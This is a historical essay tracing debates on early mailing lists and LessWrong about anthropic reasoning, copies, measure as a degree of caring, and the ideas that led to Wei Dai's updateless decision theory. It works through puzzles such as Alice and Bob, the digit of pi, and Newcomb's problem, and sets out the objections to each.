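You should decline if he pays each person separately and accept if he pays once per run. Someone who gives heads a probability of 2/3 and looks only at his own bet would decline in both cases, and someone who gives it 1/2 would accept in both, so each is right in only one case. The oracle's procedure gives the right answer in both cases without choosing between the two probabilities, because it counts instances only where their number changes the outcome.

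Schmidhuber wrote the next day that the passage about the coin reminded him of "excellent recent work" by Marcus Hutter, a computer scientist who had combined algorithmic probability with sequential decision theory into a general theory of artificial intelligence. But Hutter's ideal agent, AIXI, maximises a reward it receives through its own inputs, while Dai's oracle cares about what happens in the worlds themselves. *List of Problems That Motivated UDT* (Dai, 2012) includes the problem of formulating something like AIXI that cares about an external world instead of its sensory inputs.

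### Mallah's objections

Mallah replied on 16 February that the procedure had not eliminated measure. The oracle needs it in the first step, where it keeps only instances with significant measure, and again to apply its goal. Mallah held that any reasonable goal depends on how much measure different conscious thoughts have. For example, an oracle that promotes social welfare might maximise the number of thoughts that are happier than "life sucks". The bettor also has to know whether thoughts that follow heads have more measure than thoughts that follow tails. Mallah divided the measure of one kind of thought by the total and called the result an "effective" probability, because it works roughly like a probability in decisions.

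The calculations above partly support him. They assume that the heads worlds and the tails worlds have equal weight, and without some such assumption the bet has no answer. But they use the weight of worlds, whereas Mallah's ratio uses the weight of thoughts, and the two differ in the copying question.

Mallah granted that decision theory and anthropic reasoning have different purposes, because the first is for maximising a utility function and the second is for finding something out. He thought this might help with the reference class. In his example, choosing A would make him more likely than choosing B to think about anthropic reasoning later, and his reference class contains only thoughts that use such reasoning. This would affect his guess about how likely he is to choose A, but not the choice itself, unless he particularly liked or disliked thinking about the subject. A utility function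 can take account of all thoughts, whether or not they are in the reference class.

Part of the difficulty remained. Mallah asked how he could evaluate his utility function without knowing how to identify and measure conscious thoughts in a mathematical model of the world. He also warned that sufficiently perfect simulations would have conscious thoughts, so someone who asked the oracle whether to buy one can of vegetables or two might create a peculiar multiverse.

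Dai answered on 17 February that one can care about any property of the whole structure of computation. One can ignore whether a computation is conscious, or treat thoughts in an emulated world differently from thoughts in a "real" one, by which Dai meant a world at one's own level of emulation. Such goals are neither ill-defined nor self-defeating, and Dai saw no other reason to call a goal unreasonable. The oracle's builders could therefore tell it to disregard any minds that arise in its own simulations. This would be a value judgement that nobody could refute on purely objective grounds.

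If Dai is right about goals, only an agent whose goal mentions conscious thoughts needs a way to recognise them. But the oracle has to recognise instances of itself whatever its goal is, and Dai's answer gives no method for doing so. The oracle knows its own program and can search for it, but it still needs a rule for deciding when a physical process is running that program. The list's members had failed to agree on such a rule in 1999.

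Dai also rejected the distinction between finding things out and making decisions. He held that anthropic reasoning cannot exist apart from a decision theory, because nothing would then constrain it: "You might as well believe anything if it has no effect on your actions." In Dai's view, if no choice depends on the answer to a question, people who use a bad rule to answer it suffer no harm, so they have no way to learn that the rule is bad. This applies even to questions they care about, such as whether humanity will end soon, if they can't do anything about the answer.

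### Alice and Bob

On 28 February 2001 Dai posed a puzzle meant to show that anthropic reasoning can cost people money. Mallah quoted it in his reply on 1 March. Two strangers, Alice and Bob, have temporary amnesia and find themselves in identical virtual rooms with two buttons. Button 1 costs whoever pushes it $9. Button 2 pays Alice $10 if she pushes it and costs Bob $10 if he does. If each thinks he or she is equally likely to be either person, pushing button 2 has an average payoff of zero, which is better than losing $9, so both push it.

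Dai then supposed that Bob's mind runs on hardware that gives it a much higher measure than Alice's. Both now conclude that they are probably Bob. Once this probability exceeds 95 per cent, button 2 looks worse than the $9 loss from button 1, so both push button 1. In a second round, the experimenter swaps the hardware and reverses the payoffs of button 2, so that both think they are probably Alice, who would now be the one to lose. Both push button 1 again, and each loses $18 in total. If they had pushed button 2 in both rounds, each would have won $10 in one round and lost $10 in the other.

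Mallah saw no paradox. If the two people care equally about both people's money and know what is coming, they will push button 2 in the first round, because what counts is how much measure each person has afterwards. If each cares only about their own money, they are playing something like a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do worse if both defect than if both cooperate. Selfish players might well push button 1 twice and regret it, but Mallah regarded this as an ordinary result of game theory.

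Dai's oracle would have told them to push button 2 both times, provided it counted their money equally. But the oracle has only one goal, while Alice and Bob may each have their own. Dai had not explained why someone who might be Alice should choose as if she were also deciding for Bob, and this problem troubled him again in 2002.

### Four copies and a bit of pi

In June 2002 Finney asked the list whether he should prefer to run a very pleasant experience twice, identically, or to run it once along with a slightly less pleasant one. Dai had argued earlier that this is a matter of taste. On 14 June, in *self-sampling assumption is incorrect*, Dai (2002) realised that the self-sampling assumption (SSA) does not allow this, and devised an experiment to prove it.

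An experimenter makes a copy of you, A1, and tells him what will happen next, while the original only watches. The experimenter will copy A1 into A2, B1 and B2, and run all four on separate, identical computers. He will show A1 and A2 the millionth binary digit of pi, which is either 0 or 1, and show B1 and B2 the other number. Each must then guess the digit, which A1 does not know. A correct guess gives A1, B1 or B2 a very pleasant experience, E1, and gives A2 a slightly less pleasant one, E2. The experimenter immediately halts anyone who guesses wrong, and halts the others at the end.

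Before the further copying, A1 has to choose a strategy for all four. If they guess the number they see, A1 and A2 are right, which produces E1 and E2. If they guess the other number, B1 and B2 are right, which produces E1 twice.

Let E1 be worth 10, E2 be worth 9, and a wrong guess be worth nothing. Under SSA, someone who sees a number has a probability of 1/4 of being each of the four people:

- Guess the number shown: 1/4 × 10 + 1/4 × 9 = 4.75
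- Guess the other number: 1/4 × 10 + 1/4 × 10 = 5

Guessing the other number is the better choice whenever E1 is worth more than E2, so anyone who reasons this way must choose the two identical experiences.

Dai proposed that each person should instead consider himself to be A1, A2, B1 and B2 "simultaneously". He can then be certain what each strategy leads to without knowing the digit, because two of the four are right in either case. (The digit is the same in every universe, so the guess doesn't turn out differently in other worlds.) He only has to decide which pair of experiences he prefers. If the values of the experiences add up, E1 twice is worth 20 and E1 with E2 is worth 19, so he should choose as SSA recommends. But if he values variety, and a second run of E1 adds only 4, then E1 twice is worth 14 and E1 with E2 is still worth 19, so he should guess the number he sees.

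Dai concluded that SSA is an approximation rather than a principle of correct reasoning, and that it works when the value of a set of experiences is close to the sum of their separate values.

### Must the values of separate lives add up?

Finney doubted that such a preference for variety could be rational. To avoid the question of whether identical experiences count twice, he gave B2 a different experience, E1′, which is about as good as E1 and better than E2. He thought E1 with E1′ must surely be better than E1 with E2. Standish did not see how the value of the pair could be anything but the sum of the two values, each weighted by its probability. He thought variety matters only to someone who still has the first experience when he gets the second, and in Dai's experiment nobody has both.

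Dai answered both objections on 15 June. He told Finney that E1 and E1′ might be so similar that one would still prefer the pair with E2. To answer Standish, he replaced the experiences with prizes that the copies win for the original. One can prefer a television to a stereo and still prefer one of each to two televisions. The original keeps both prizes, so Standish's objection does not apply here. Dai added that the history of decision theory consists of dropping unnecessary constraints on what people may want. Early theories assumed that people maximise expected money, and later ones let utility be any function of money.

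In his reply of 18 June, Finney argued in three steps. In a single universe, nobody should prefer an even chance of E1 or E2 to a certain E1. The same should hold if the universe splits and both outcomes occur, because the people in each branch have the same information as in a single universe and may never learn which theory is true. It also should not matter whether the whole universe splits or only a person does. Finney thought the twentieth apple is worth less than the first because by then he is sick of apples. If he could eat one piece of fruit in each of twenty universes and apples were his favourite, he would eat an apple in all of them.

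Dai accepted the first stage on 27 June but rejected the second. We cannot see other branches, but we can use theory to work out what happens in them, which may be enough to change what we want in our own. The apple example does not settle this, because it concerns only how much someone enjoys each piece of fruit. Finney would have to show that nobody may care about the collection of lives as a whole, but his argument assumes this by treating two outcomes that both happen as if only one could.

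In a postscript to the same message, Dai retracted his claim that SSA is incorrect and wrote that he had probably been using it incorrectly.

### The television, the stereo and the prisoner's dilemma

Dai (2002) explained the retraction on 15 July. He had forgotten that the copies are several people whose decisions interact, so the problem calls for game theory. In his example, two copies, A and B, choose between option 1 and option 2 without knowing which of them they are, and the original receives the prizes. When Finney asked why the copies should care what the original wins, Dai agreed that they feel a kind of brotherly fondness for him.

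Under option 1, A wins a good television and B wins a stereo. Under option 2, A wins a worse television and B wins the good one. Taken singly, the good television is the best prize and the stereo the worst, but the original would rather have a television and a stereo than two televisions. Let the single prizes be worth 10 for the good television, 8 for the worse one and 6 for the stereo. Let the four possible pairs have these values:

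| | B chooses option 1 | B chooses option 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **A chooses option 1** | Good television and stereo: 16 | Two good televisions: 13 |
| **A chooses option 2** | Worse television and stereo: 14 | Worse and good television: 12 |

Under the method Dai now rejected, each copy considers only the prize he himself will win. Option 1 is then worth 1/2 × 10 + 1/2 × 6 = 8 and option 2 is worth 1/2 × 8 + 1/2 × 10 = 9, so both copies choose option 2 and the original gets the worst pair in the table. A copy who considers himself to be both A and B values option 1 at 16 and option 2 at 12, so he chooses option 1.

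Game theory also leads to option 1. It looks for a Nash equilibrium, a combination of choices in which no player can do better by changing only his own. Suppose you expect the other copy to choose option 1. If you do the same, the original gets 16, whichever copy you are. If you choose option 2, he gets 14 if you are A and 13 if you are B, for an average of 13.5. You therefore have no reason to switch, and option 1 for both is an equilibrium. With these numbers, option 2 for both is not one, since a copy who switches from it raises the average from 12 to 13.5. Other numbers can make it an equilibrium too, but Dai thought the copies would then coordinate on the better one. (His message twice has "option 2" where this analysis gives option 1, and he corrected both slips two days later.)

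The same method solves the problem with pi. Suppose a copy who values variety expects the other three to guess the number they see. If he does the same, the result is E1 and E2, worth 19. If he alone guesses the other number, he makes one of the two correct guesses wrong if he is A1 or A2, and adds another E1 if he is B1 or B2. The four cases are worth 9, 10, 23 and 23. Their average is 16.25, which is below 19, so he should not switch. SSA therefore does not force anyone to choose identical experiences, as long as he counts everything his choice affects and not only his own experience.

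Considering yourself to be everyone had given the right answer in both games, but Dai gave it up because of a third, which he called the Amnesiac Prisoner's Dilemma. Players A and B have forgotten who they are. If both cooperate, each gets one year in prison, and if both defect, each gets five. If only one defects, he gets three months and the other gets ten years. A player who considers himself to be both A and B compares one year with five and cooperates. But whether he is A or B, defecting would cut his own sentence from one year to three months if the other player cooperates, and from ten years to five if the other defects. Defection by both is therefore the only equilibrium.

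Dai held that cooperating here "contradicts our intuition" and that the method recommending it must therefore be wrong in general. This argument works only for those who share the intuition. The players are different people with different interests, and Dai assumed, though Finney did not, that defection is the rational choice when such people cannot make binding agreements.

### Finney's mirror

On 12 July, Finney told the list that he had reached about page 100 of James Joyce's *Foundations of Causal Decision Theory*, which Dai had recommended. He had not known what decision theory was, and had thought it trivial because one simply picks the best outcome. Four days later he questioned Dai's new position.

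He first asked why the example included amnesia, since the game is the same for A and B. Dai agreed that the amnesia should make no difference, and said that this counted against his former method. A player who remembered that he was A would defect, so a player who had forgotten should not cooperate merely because he now considered himself to be both A and B.

Finney then brought up superrationality, which Douglas Hofstadter had introduced in *Metamagical Themas* in 1985, according to Issa Rice's *Timeline of decision theory*. Hofstadter held that two equally rational players facing the same problem will reach the same answer, and that each should take this into account when choosing. In the prisoner's dilemma, they will then cooperate. Finney thought that cooperation would also follow from evidential decision theory, because one player's cooperation makes the other's more likely, but not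 from causal decision theory. Dai replied on 17 July that this mixed up two subjects, because the dispute between the evidential and causal theories concerns a single agent, while the prisoner's dilemma has two players and belongs to game theory.

Finney also asked whether someone should firmly decide in advance to cooperate if he knows that an experimenter will copy him and that his two copies will then play the prisoner's dilemma. Dai thought so, as long as the decision would bind the copies. But this is in tension with his analysis of the game itself. Before the copying, the best plan is for both copies to cooperate and serve one year each. After it, though nothing else has happened and the person knew about the copying all along, that plan is no longer an equilibrium, and two copies who had made no commitment would each serve five years.

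On 17 July Finney sharpened the case by supposing that A and B are deterministic programs. Any random numbers they need come from an internal generator that follows a fixed rule, and the experimenter copies its state along with everything else. Both copies then go through exactly the same steps. To look for a Nash equilibrium, you ask what happens if you change your choice while the other player keeps his. Finney pointed out that this is physically impossible here, because the other copy cannot choose differently from you. Only two of the four outcomes in the game's table can occur, and the better one is that both cooperate.

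He applied the idea to Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick had discussed in 1969. In the usual version, you may take the first of two boxes or both. The second box always contains $1,000, and an experimenter puts $1,000,000 in the first if he has predicted that you will take only that one. His predictions are almost always right. Under causal decision theory, you should take both, because the money is already in place and your choice cannot change what the boxes contain.

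Finney suggested how the experimenter might know the subject's choice in advance. The subject is a deterministic program. The experimenter runs it until it chooses, rewinds it to the start, fills the boxes accordingly, and runs it again. The subject knows it will face the choice twice but cannot tell which time this is. Finney reasoned that there is a 50 per cent chance this is the first run, in which case the subject's decision does cause the experimenter to fill the box. This might be enough to justify taking one box even on a causal analysis.

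Dai went further in his reply on 18 July. He said the subject should think of himself as both runs, so the probability that his decision affects the money is 1. Otherwise, Dai asked, how would one compute the payoff of taking only one box? If this is the second run, the payoff depends on what the subject did in the first. He cannot guess at that separately from his current decision, because he did then whatever he is about to do now.

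In the same message, Dai conceded the main point, that game theory is unnecessary when there are two identical deterministic computations. You should consider yourself to be both, and it "would not work" to think there is a 50 per cent chance of being either. He kept the equilibrium analysis for the games he had posed on 15 July, because the copies in the television game might have independent sources of random numbers and the amnesiac prisoners were never copies of one person.

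The *Timeline of decision theory* records that Dai later described Finney's remarks as "pretty close to some of the ideas behind TDT". TDT is Yudkowsky's timeless decision theory, which *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky, 2009) sums up as the rule that you should choose as though you controlled the output of the abstract computation you carry out. Finney's subject does this when he chooses for both runs. But Finney spoke only of exact duplicates and proposed no general theory, and neither he nor Dai pursued the matter at the time. Dai had forgotten the exchange when he came across it again years later.

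### How the idea came back

Dai stated the idea in February 2001 and withdrew it in favour of Nash equilibrium in July 2002. Three days after explaining why he had withdrawn it, he accepted it again for perfect copies. He returned to decisions across many worlds on 11 August 2002, in "a framework for multiverse decision theory". In *against UD+ASSA, part 1*, Dai (2007) again used perfect copies in the story of the ten-sided die.

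This time Finney asked why the copies had to be identical, since he thought the argument worked equally well if they had hours or days to become different people. You would then find it compelling to think you were in the crowded universe, but you would still give the answer that supports your family in the most universes. Finney took this to show that the thought experiment was flawed, because people would ignore the subjective probability even where it was most convincing. Dai drew the opposite conclusion and asked "why bother" with the probability if we end up ignoring it. He had required identical copies only to avoid saying what the scientist does when the copies disagree.

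The dispute about variety also returned on 7 June 2009, when Dai (2009), in *indexical uncertainty and the Axiom of Independence*, traced it to a basic axiom of expected-utility theory. The axiom requires that you prefer A to B if and only if you prefer a gamble that yields A with probability *p* and C otherwise to one that yields B with probability *p* and C otherwise. This is reasonable if only one outcome can be real, because C then never occurs together with A or B. With the axiom, you can value each possible outcome separately and add up the results, as Finney and Standish had wanted to do in 2002. But if *p* is the probability that you are the original and not the clone, both outcomes occur, and the value of one may depend on the other.

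In Dai's example, someone copies you while you sleep, and both of you wake in identical rooms with three buttons. Button A gives you vaccine A, button B gives you vaccine B, and button C gives vaccine A to the original and vaccine B to the clone. You want at least one of you to receive an effective vaccine. Dai did not say how likely each vaccine is to work, so suppose that exactly one works and you have no idea which. If both of you push A, there is a 50 per cent chance that both are immune and a 50 per cent chance that neither is. If both push C, exactly one of you is certain to be immune. The expected number of immune people is one in both cases, so someone who added up separate values for each copy would be indifferent between the buttons.

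The example is stronger than the one about pi, because hardly anyone would call it irrational to want at least one survivor. The probability of being the original also has no effect on the choice. If you describe the outcome of pushing A as "I receive vaccine A", you cannot value it until you know what happens to your counterpart. Describing it as "both of us receive vaccine A" includes that information, and the outcome is then the same whichever one you are.

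Vladimir Nesov, a contributor to LessWrong, replied that an agent should compare whole strategies instead of separate actions. The agent's uncertainty about where it is then limits it to strategies that prescribe the same action in situations it cannot tell apart. Two months later, Dai designed the first version of UDT so that an agent chooses for all instances of itself at once.

In *another attempt to explain udt*, Vladimir Slepnev later summarised the theory as "You're all your copies at once", nearly the same terms that Dai had used and then retracted in 2002. Until you learn whether it is Monday or Tuesday, you can act as if it were both. In the comments, Slepnev listed open problems, including how agents who know each other's programs should play games in which their interests differ.

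The Amnesiac Prisoner's Dilemma raises this problem in a simple form, since its players are not copies and may not reason alike. A commenter who returned to Slepnev's list thirteen years later still considered it unsolved. He imagined a population whose members cooperate because they expect to meet others who reason as they do, except for one mutant who reasons causally and defects. Everyone knows that the mutant exists, but nobody knows who it is. Under the prison terms in Dai's game, the mutant serves three months whenever it plays, its partner serves ten years, and everyone else serves one year.

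## Measure as a statement of how much one cares

Mallah had pointed out that Dai's oracle needs a weight for each world before it can compare its possible answers. In December 2001, ten months after that exchange, Dai asked the list why an agent should use the weights that the universes really have, if they have any.

### The bet on universe A

In *relevance of the real measure*, Dai (2001) imagined that only two universes are logically possible, A with measure 0.9 and B with measure 0.1. Both are deterministic, and their histories are identical until a time T, when an experiment gives the result "a" in A and "b" in B. Before T, someone offers you a $10 bet on "a" at even odds. You have an instance in each universe, and because their histories are identical up to that point, both accept or both decline. Accepting gains you $10 in A and costs you $10 in B.

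If you weight the universes by measure, accepting is worth 0.9 × $10 − 0.1 × $10 = $8, so you should accept. If you instead weight them by how much you care about each, giving *w* to A and 1 − *w* to B, accepting is worth 10*w* − 10(1 − *w*) = 20*w* − 10 dollars. This is positive if *w* is above 1/2 and negative if it is below, so someone who cares more about B than about A should decline, even though B has only a tenth of the measure.

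Dai saw nothing irrational in such a person. Measure affects a decision only if it enters the utility function, and he could not see why it must. He thought you could decline even if A had measure 1 and B had measure 0, because B would still have "some sort of platonic existence" and you might care about it more. He anticipated the objection that most people behave roughly as if they used the real measure, and answered that "most" depends on a measure for counting people. Universe B might be full of people who care only about B, and someone who shared their concern would act as if he expected most people to be like that.

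The question arose from a dispute with Schmidhuber over the Speed Prior, a measure that gives less weight to universes that take longer to compute. Dai had argued for a broader measure. He now asked why they were arguing about what the real measure is if a utility function can ignore it.

### Finney's defence of an objective measure

Finney replied on 21 December that Dai had left out half of the theory. Besides describing which universes exist, the theory includes a rule that your probability of experiencing something is proportional to its measure. Without this rule, measure would be meaningless and the theory would explain nothing. You are therefore likely to see "a", whatever you care about. Finney compared the bet with one in a single universe where "a" has a 90 per cent chance. Someone who cares only about what happens if "b" occurs could bet on "b" and be rational "in a certain sense",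 but the bet would usually turn out badly for him.

Dai answered that in a single universe, evolution would eliminate such people, but in the multiverse they survive and do very well in the universes they care about. Your position is symmetrical to theirs, since you do well in the universes you care about and poorly in the ones they care about. He also denied that utility should depend on experience at all, since everyone would then endlessly re-run simulations of their favourite experiences. Finney thought such re-runs might leave people open to unexpected threats, but would not rule out in advance that they were the best thing to do. Dai replied that on this view the only reason to guard against threats would be to fit in more re-runs.

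Finney granted that people in low-measure worlds may come to predict low-measure events, but he held that the symmetry still fails because each of us is more likely to encounter the high-measure worlds, and "that is what measure means". He asked Dai to imagine simulating two worlds with conscious inhabitants. Labelling one world 0.9 and the other 0.1 would not affect anyone's life. Running the first world nine times as often might plausibly make its inhabitants' experiences more likely, although Finney thought this relied on assumptions as arbitrary as his own rule. Dai pointed out that the inhabitants would not notice the extra runs either, and that it was still not obvious why they should care nine times as much about that world.

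Finney's conclusion follows from what he means by measure. But Dai could accept the definition and still ask why he should care most about the worlds he is likely to see. He noted that people write wills and set up foundations although they will never see the effects. This is a good answer about what to want, but unlike Finney's rule, it does not help someone who asks what he will see after time T. Dai replied that we need a decision theory to know what a prediction means.

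That evening Dai proposed an alternative to what he called the list's "standard model". In his alternative, all possible universes exist and there is no objective measure. A measure is part of the utility function and specifies how much one cares about each universe, so it is "an arbitrary and subjective choice". The task of a theory of everything is then to work out how to behave, given the measure one has adopted. For example, an ordinary computer seems to need an enormous number of steps to simulate a large quantum computer, so the Speed Prior gives little weight to universes that contain large quantum computers. Dai concluded that anyone who adopts this prior as a measure of concern should act as if such computers were impossible.

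George Levy, another member, replied a few hours later with an example in which changing whom one counts reverses the decision. Someone who counts only the branches in which he survives could justify "quantum suicide", a plan to die in every branch where he fails to win the lottery. If he also counts what happens to his family, he should work overtime and buy life insurance instead.

Dai took up this example in a January 2003 message, which Tim May quoted and answered in *Quantum Decision Theory* (May, 2003). Dai suggested that people who care only about the branch they are in, and people who care only about branches where they survive, could both be described as agents with preferences over the whole multiverse and special utility functions. He admitted that he did not know which utility function one should have. May objected that branches have no causal influence on one another, so causal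 decision theory rules out choosing for the sake of other branches. But someone who chooses before a branching does affect all the branches that follow. May's objection therefore limits which branches a choice can affect, but leaves open how much weight an agent should give to those branches.

### Moving a number from probability to utility

Dai's proposal changes what the weights mean without requiring anyone to choose differently. Expected utility is a sum of products, each of a probability and a utility. If you halve the probability of a universe and double the utility of everything that happens in it, their product stays the same. The bet on universe A can therefore be written in two ways:

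- Measure as probability: 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−10) = 9 − 1 = 8
- Measure as concern: 0.5 × 18 + 0.5 × (−2) = 9 − 1 = 8

In the second line, the agent considers the universes equally probable but counts each dollar as 1.8 in A and 0.2 in B. He accepts and declines the same bets as the agent in the first line, so nobody can tell from their choices which has unusual beliefs and which has unusual values. But exchanging probabilities for values can't give weight to a universe whose probability is zero, and it requires the values of separate universes to add up, which they don't for someone who wants variety across universes.

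In February 2003, in a reply to Yudkowsky on the Extropians list, Dai gave an example in which two people have to assign measure differently. A computer is supposed to print the millionth binary digit of pi, but it prints the wrong digit in 1 per cent of the branches. You see a 0 and have to guess the true digit, with a reward for a right answer and an equally severe punishment for a wrong one.

An egoist, who cares about his own future experience, starts with a probability of 0.5 that the digit is 0 and updates it to 0.99 after seeing a 0. If the reward is worth 1 and the punishment −1, guessing 0 is worth 0.99 − 0.01 = 0.98 to him. An altruist, who cares about everyone in all branches, keeps the probability at 0.5. He reasons that if the digit is 0, people with 99 per cent of his original measure see a 0 and will get the reward. If the digit is 1, people with 1 per cent of it see a 0 and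 will get the punishment. Guessing 0 is therefore worth 0.5 × 0.99 − 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.49 to him. Both guess 0, although the guess has a different value for each.

Dai warned that the altruist must not also update, because he would then count the printout twice. The odds in favour of 0 would be 9,801 to 1 instead of 99 to 1. The error makes no difference here, but it would if the punishment were a thousand times as bad as the reward is good and you could refuse to guess. Both people should then refuse, but an altruist who had counted the printout twice would guess. Dai found it strange that empirical evidence never changes the altruist's probabilities for mathematical statements, and doubted that any human could reason this way in daily life.

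Values can also affect the probability we infer from a bet. Matolcsi (2026), in *Probabilities are not the right concept*, gives an example based on Sleeping Beauty, who wakes once after heads and twice after tails. Each time, she chooses between a chocolate if the coin landed heads and a chocolate if a random number generator gives a number below *p*. Her probability of heads is the value of *p* at which she is indifferent between the two.

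If two forgotten chocolates are worth twice as much as one, she is indifferent when 1/2 = 1/2 × *p* + 1/2 × 2*p*, so her probability of heads is 1/3. If a second identical chocolate adds nothing, only the chance of getting at least one matters, and she is indifferent when 1/2 = 1/2 × *p* + 1/2 × (1 − (1 − *p*)²), so the probability is about 0.38. Matolcsi concludes that probability is useful for questions about rain or inflation, but that for questions about copies and simulations one should ask which action is better.

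### Four interpretations of probability

By 2007 Dai had used the idea of measure as concern to argue that nobody needs an objective measure. In December 2009, four months after he published UDT, he compared that idea with three other interpretations of probability he had considered or held. In *What Are Probabilities, Anyway?*, Dai (2009) starts from the view that probabilities are weights on possible histories of the world and asks what the weights mean.

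| Which worlds are real | What a probability represents | Dai's objections |
|---|---|---|
| Only one | Belief about which world is real | It seems arbitrary which one is real. Most possible worlds are lifeless, so we would be very lucky to be alive. We know nothing about the process that selects the real world. |
| All | Belief about which world one is in | Before observing anything, one has no reason to favour any world, but the weights cannot all be equal. |
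| All, to different degrees | How real each world is | The degrees seem arbitrary, and we know nothing about the process that sets them. |
| All | How much one cares about each world | It seems arbitrary which worlds one cares about, and this adds another hard problem to those about values. |

All four have the problem of arbitrariness. A prior should represent total ignorance, but anyone who looks at a particular prior can learn something from it. The universal distribution, for example, reveals which universal computer its author chose. Dai argued that we should trust evolution to have given us a sensible prior only to the extent that it works like Bayesian updating, and we would then have to ask what prior it started from.

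Dai leaned towards the fourth interpretation because it tolerates arbitrariness best, since people may be allowed to have arbitrary values. He also thought it suits UDT, in which ordinary updating is an approximation that works in most situations. When a reader asked whether the difference between a creationist and an atheist was now a matter of taste, Dai said that the initial weights would have to come from moral philosophy, as the utility function already must. Given the weights, some beliefs and decisions would still be right and others wrong.

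The reader then asked why he should not adopt a "wishful-thinking" prior, with all its weight on worlds where everything turns out as he would like. Dai replied that the reader presumably cares about other worlds too, and would refuse for the same reason he does not change his utility function to make everything infinitely good. Dai also asked whether the reader would put all his money into lottery tickets if someone proved to him that all possible worlds are real. If not, Dai suggested, he already cares more about simple worlds.

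This works against someone who has ordinary preferences and is tempted to replace them, but it gives no reason to have ordinary preferences in the first place. One commenter instead rejected wishful thinking because he had tried it when he was younger and experienced failure. He took his memories as evidence that his future experience would be orderly too, which brings back the connection between measure and experience that Finney had defended in 2001.

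### Caring about simple worlds

In February 2014 the mathematician Scott Garrabrant defended a version of Dai's fourth interpretation in a dialogue called "Preferences without Existence". He believed in a multiverse at least as large as Tegmark's, but denied that any part of it exists more or is more likely than another. In the dialogue, A tells B about a civilisation that evolved in the Game of Life, a grid of cells that follow a simple rule. The civilisation now faces a doomsday device, and B hopes that the creatures survive. He still hopes so when he hears that the simulation has stopped, because the rule and the starting pattern determine what happens to them whether or not anyone computes it. When A admits that the rule actually takes millions of bits to describe, B still wishes the creatures well, but "not nearly as much".

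If B halves his concern for a world with every extra bit needed to describe it, a world that takes 20 more bits than another counts for about a millionth as much. He then makes the same choices as someone who believes simple worlds are more probable. A objects that B doesn't really anticipate seeing simple things. B replies that he prepares for them, because he cares more about what he does when he sees them, and he asks how that differs from anticipation.

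Benya (2014), in *I like simplicity, but not THAT much*, explained what this implies for someone who sees an orderly world. Every possible experience occurs, including those in which the world looks simple. But many complicated worlds have looked simple so far, so on this view an orderly appearance does not let you conclude that your world is simple. If you care mainly about simple worlds, you should act as if you lived in one, even though most of the equally real people who reason this way live in complicated ones.

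Dai, commenting on Benya, doubted that we should give simplicity this role. He thought that because a brain holds only a finite amount of information, nobody can distribute their concern too differently from every universal distribution. An agent that uses such a distribution may therefore look reasonable to us even though it has the wrong values. But this limit is weak. If a program of *n* bits computes your weights, the universal distribution gives each world at least about 2^(−*n*) of the weight you give it. Even if your values take only 100 bits to describe, the weights could differ by a factor of 10^30.

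Vladimir Nesov suggested that evolution explains why we expect order, since it eliminated minds that expected things to happen precisely because they had never happened before. He admitted that he relied on his own preference for simplicity in choosing this explanation over one in which magic had produced the same minds. As Dai had said in 2001, minds with other expectations would do well in other universes.

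### What evidence could support such a theory?

Philosophers of physics faced a similar problem with the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics. Greaves (2003), in *Understanding Deutsch's Probability in a Deterministic Multiverse*, proposed treating the probabilities as the degrees to which an agent cares about her future branches. Dai left these degrees to the agent, but Greaves held that they must match the weights that quantum mechanics gives the branches, and concluded that we should accept this as a basic principle of rational action.

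Price (2008), in *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions*, gave this "caring measure" qualified approval. He thought it took seriously that the agent is choosing for all branches, but noted that such an agent might have preferences about the multiverse as a whole. Even if she cares about her successors on each branch, it does not follow that she must maximise a weighted sum of their welfare. Price's point supports Dai's freedom to choose weights and his earlier claim that the values of separate lives need not be additive.

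Greaves saw that her principle had to explain how observations could test the theory, as well as guide action. If a theory predicts that every outcome occurs on some branch, it is hard to see how any observation could count for or against it. She thought that weighting branches by concern would allow observations to confirm the theory, on an account of confirmation that she considered plausible but not self-evident. Kent (2009), in *One world versus many*, objected that a reason to care less about people on some branches is not a reason to neglect their observations when we test a theory. He did not think it scientifically respectable to declare, without further justification, that observations on low-weight branches do not count.

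The problem remains. *Does the Actuality of Life Favor Many Actual Histories?* (2026) accepts that histories containing life are actual however small their total weight, but holds that a low-weight branch does not strongly support the theory merely by containing what we observe. Kent's objection is even harder for Dai to answer than for Greaves, because Greaves uses weights supplied by physics, while Dai lets each agent choose them. An agent can use Dai's proposal to decide how to act on a theory of everything, but not as evidence that the theory is true. Such evidence still seems to require Finney's connection between measure and experience, or something like it.

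### Can anyone be wrong?

In the comments on Benya's post, kokotajlod objected to Garrabrant that one could defend any belief by choosing suitable values. For example, someone who insists that a teapot orbits between Mars and Jupiter has infinitely many copies, in a large enough multiverse, whose solar systems contain such a teapot, and he can say that those are the copies he cares about. Garrabrant answered that he was trying to value all worlds equally, but that "equally" has no meaning for infinitely many worlds until one chooses a measure, and that a simplicity measure came closest to equal treatment. When kokotajlod pressed him, Garrabrant conceded that there is no objective difference between his own case and the teapot believer's.

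The reader then imagined a society divided over which measure of simplicity to use, so that its members expect different results from a new particle collider. The experiment could not settle the dispute, because those who had bet on the wrong result would say that they must be in a more complicated world than they had hoped, and that they had never made a prediction. Similarly, in Dai's 2001 example, someone who uses the Speed Prior to decide how much to care about each universe and then sees a large quantum computer at work learns only that he is in a universe he cares little about.

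In *Terminal and Instrumental Beliefs*, Garrabrant (2014) tried to explain how beliefs can be wrong even if probabilities express how much one cares. When he says that a biased coin has a 90 per cent chance of heads, he means that he cares nine times as much about the futures in which it lands heads. He would therefore rather receive a dollar if it lands heads than if it doesn't, though he doesn't want it to land heads. Someone else may think the coin is fair because most coins are. This belief is instrumental, meaning that they derive it from a more basic one, such as a preference for simple explanations. It is wrong if the derivation is faulty, for instance because they overlooked that Garrabrant had picked the coin for a thought experiment. A basic or "terminal" belief cannot be wrong in this way. Mathematical statements keep their ordinary probabilities, so one can also be mistaken about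 a digit of pi.

On this view, people can still often be wrong about everyday matters. Most people who disagree about a coin or a medicine share roughly the same starting weights, and at least one of them has reasoned badly or lacks information. But for people whose weights truly differ, Garrabrant accepted that someone who cares only about worlds where God exists, and whose idea of God is consistent, should act as if God exists and is not objectively mistaken.

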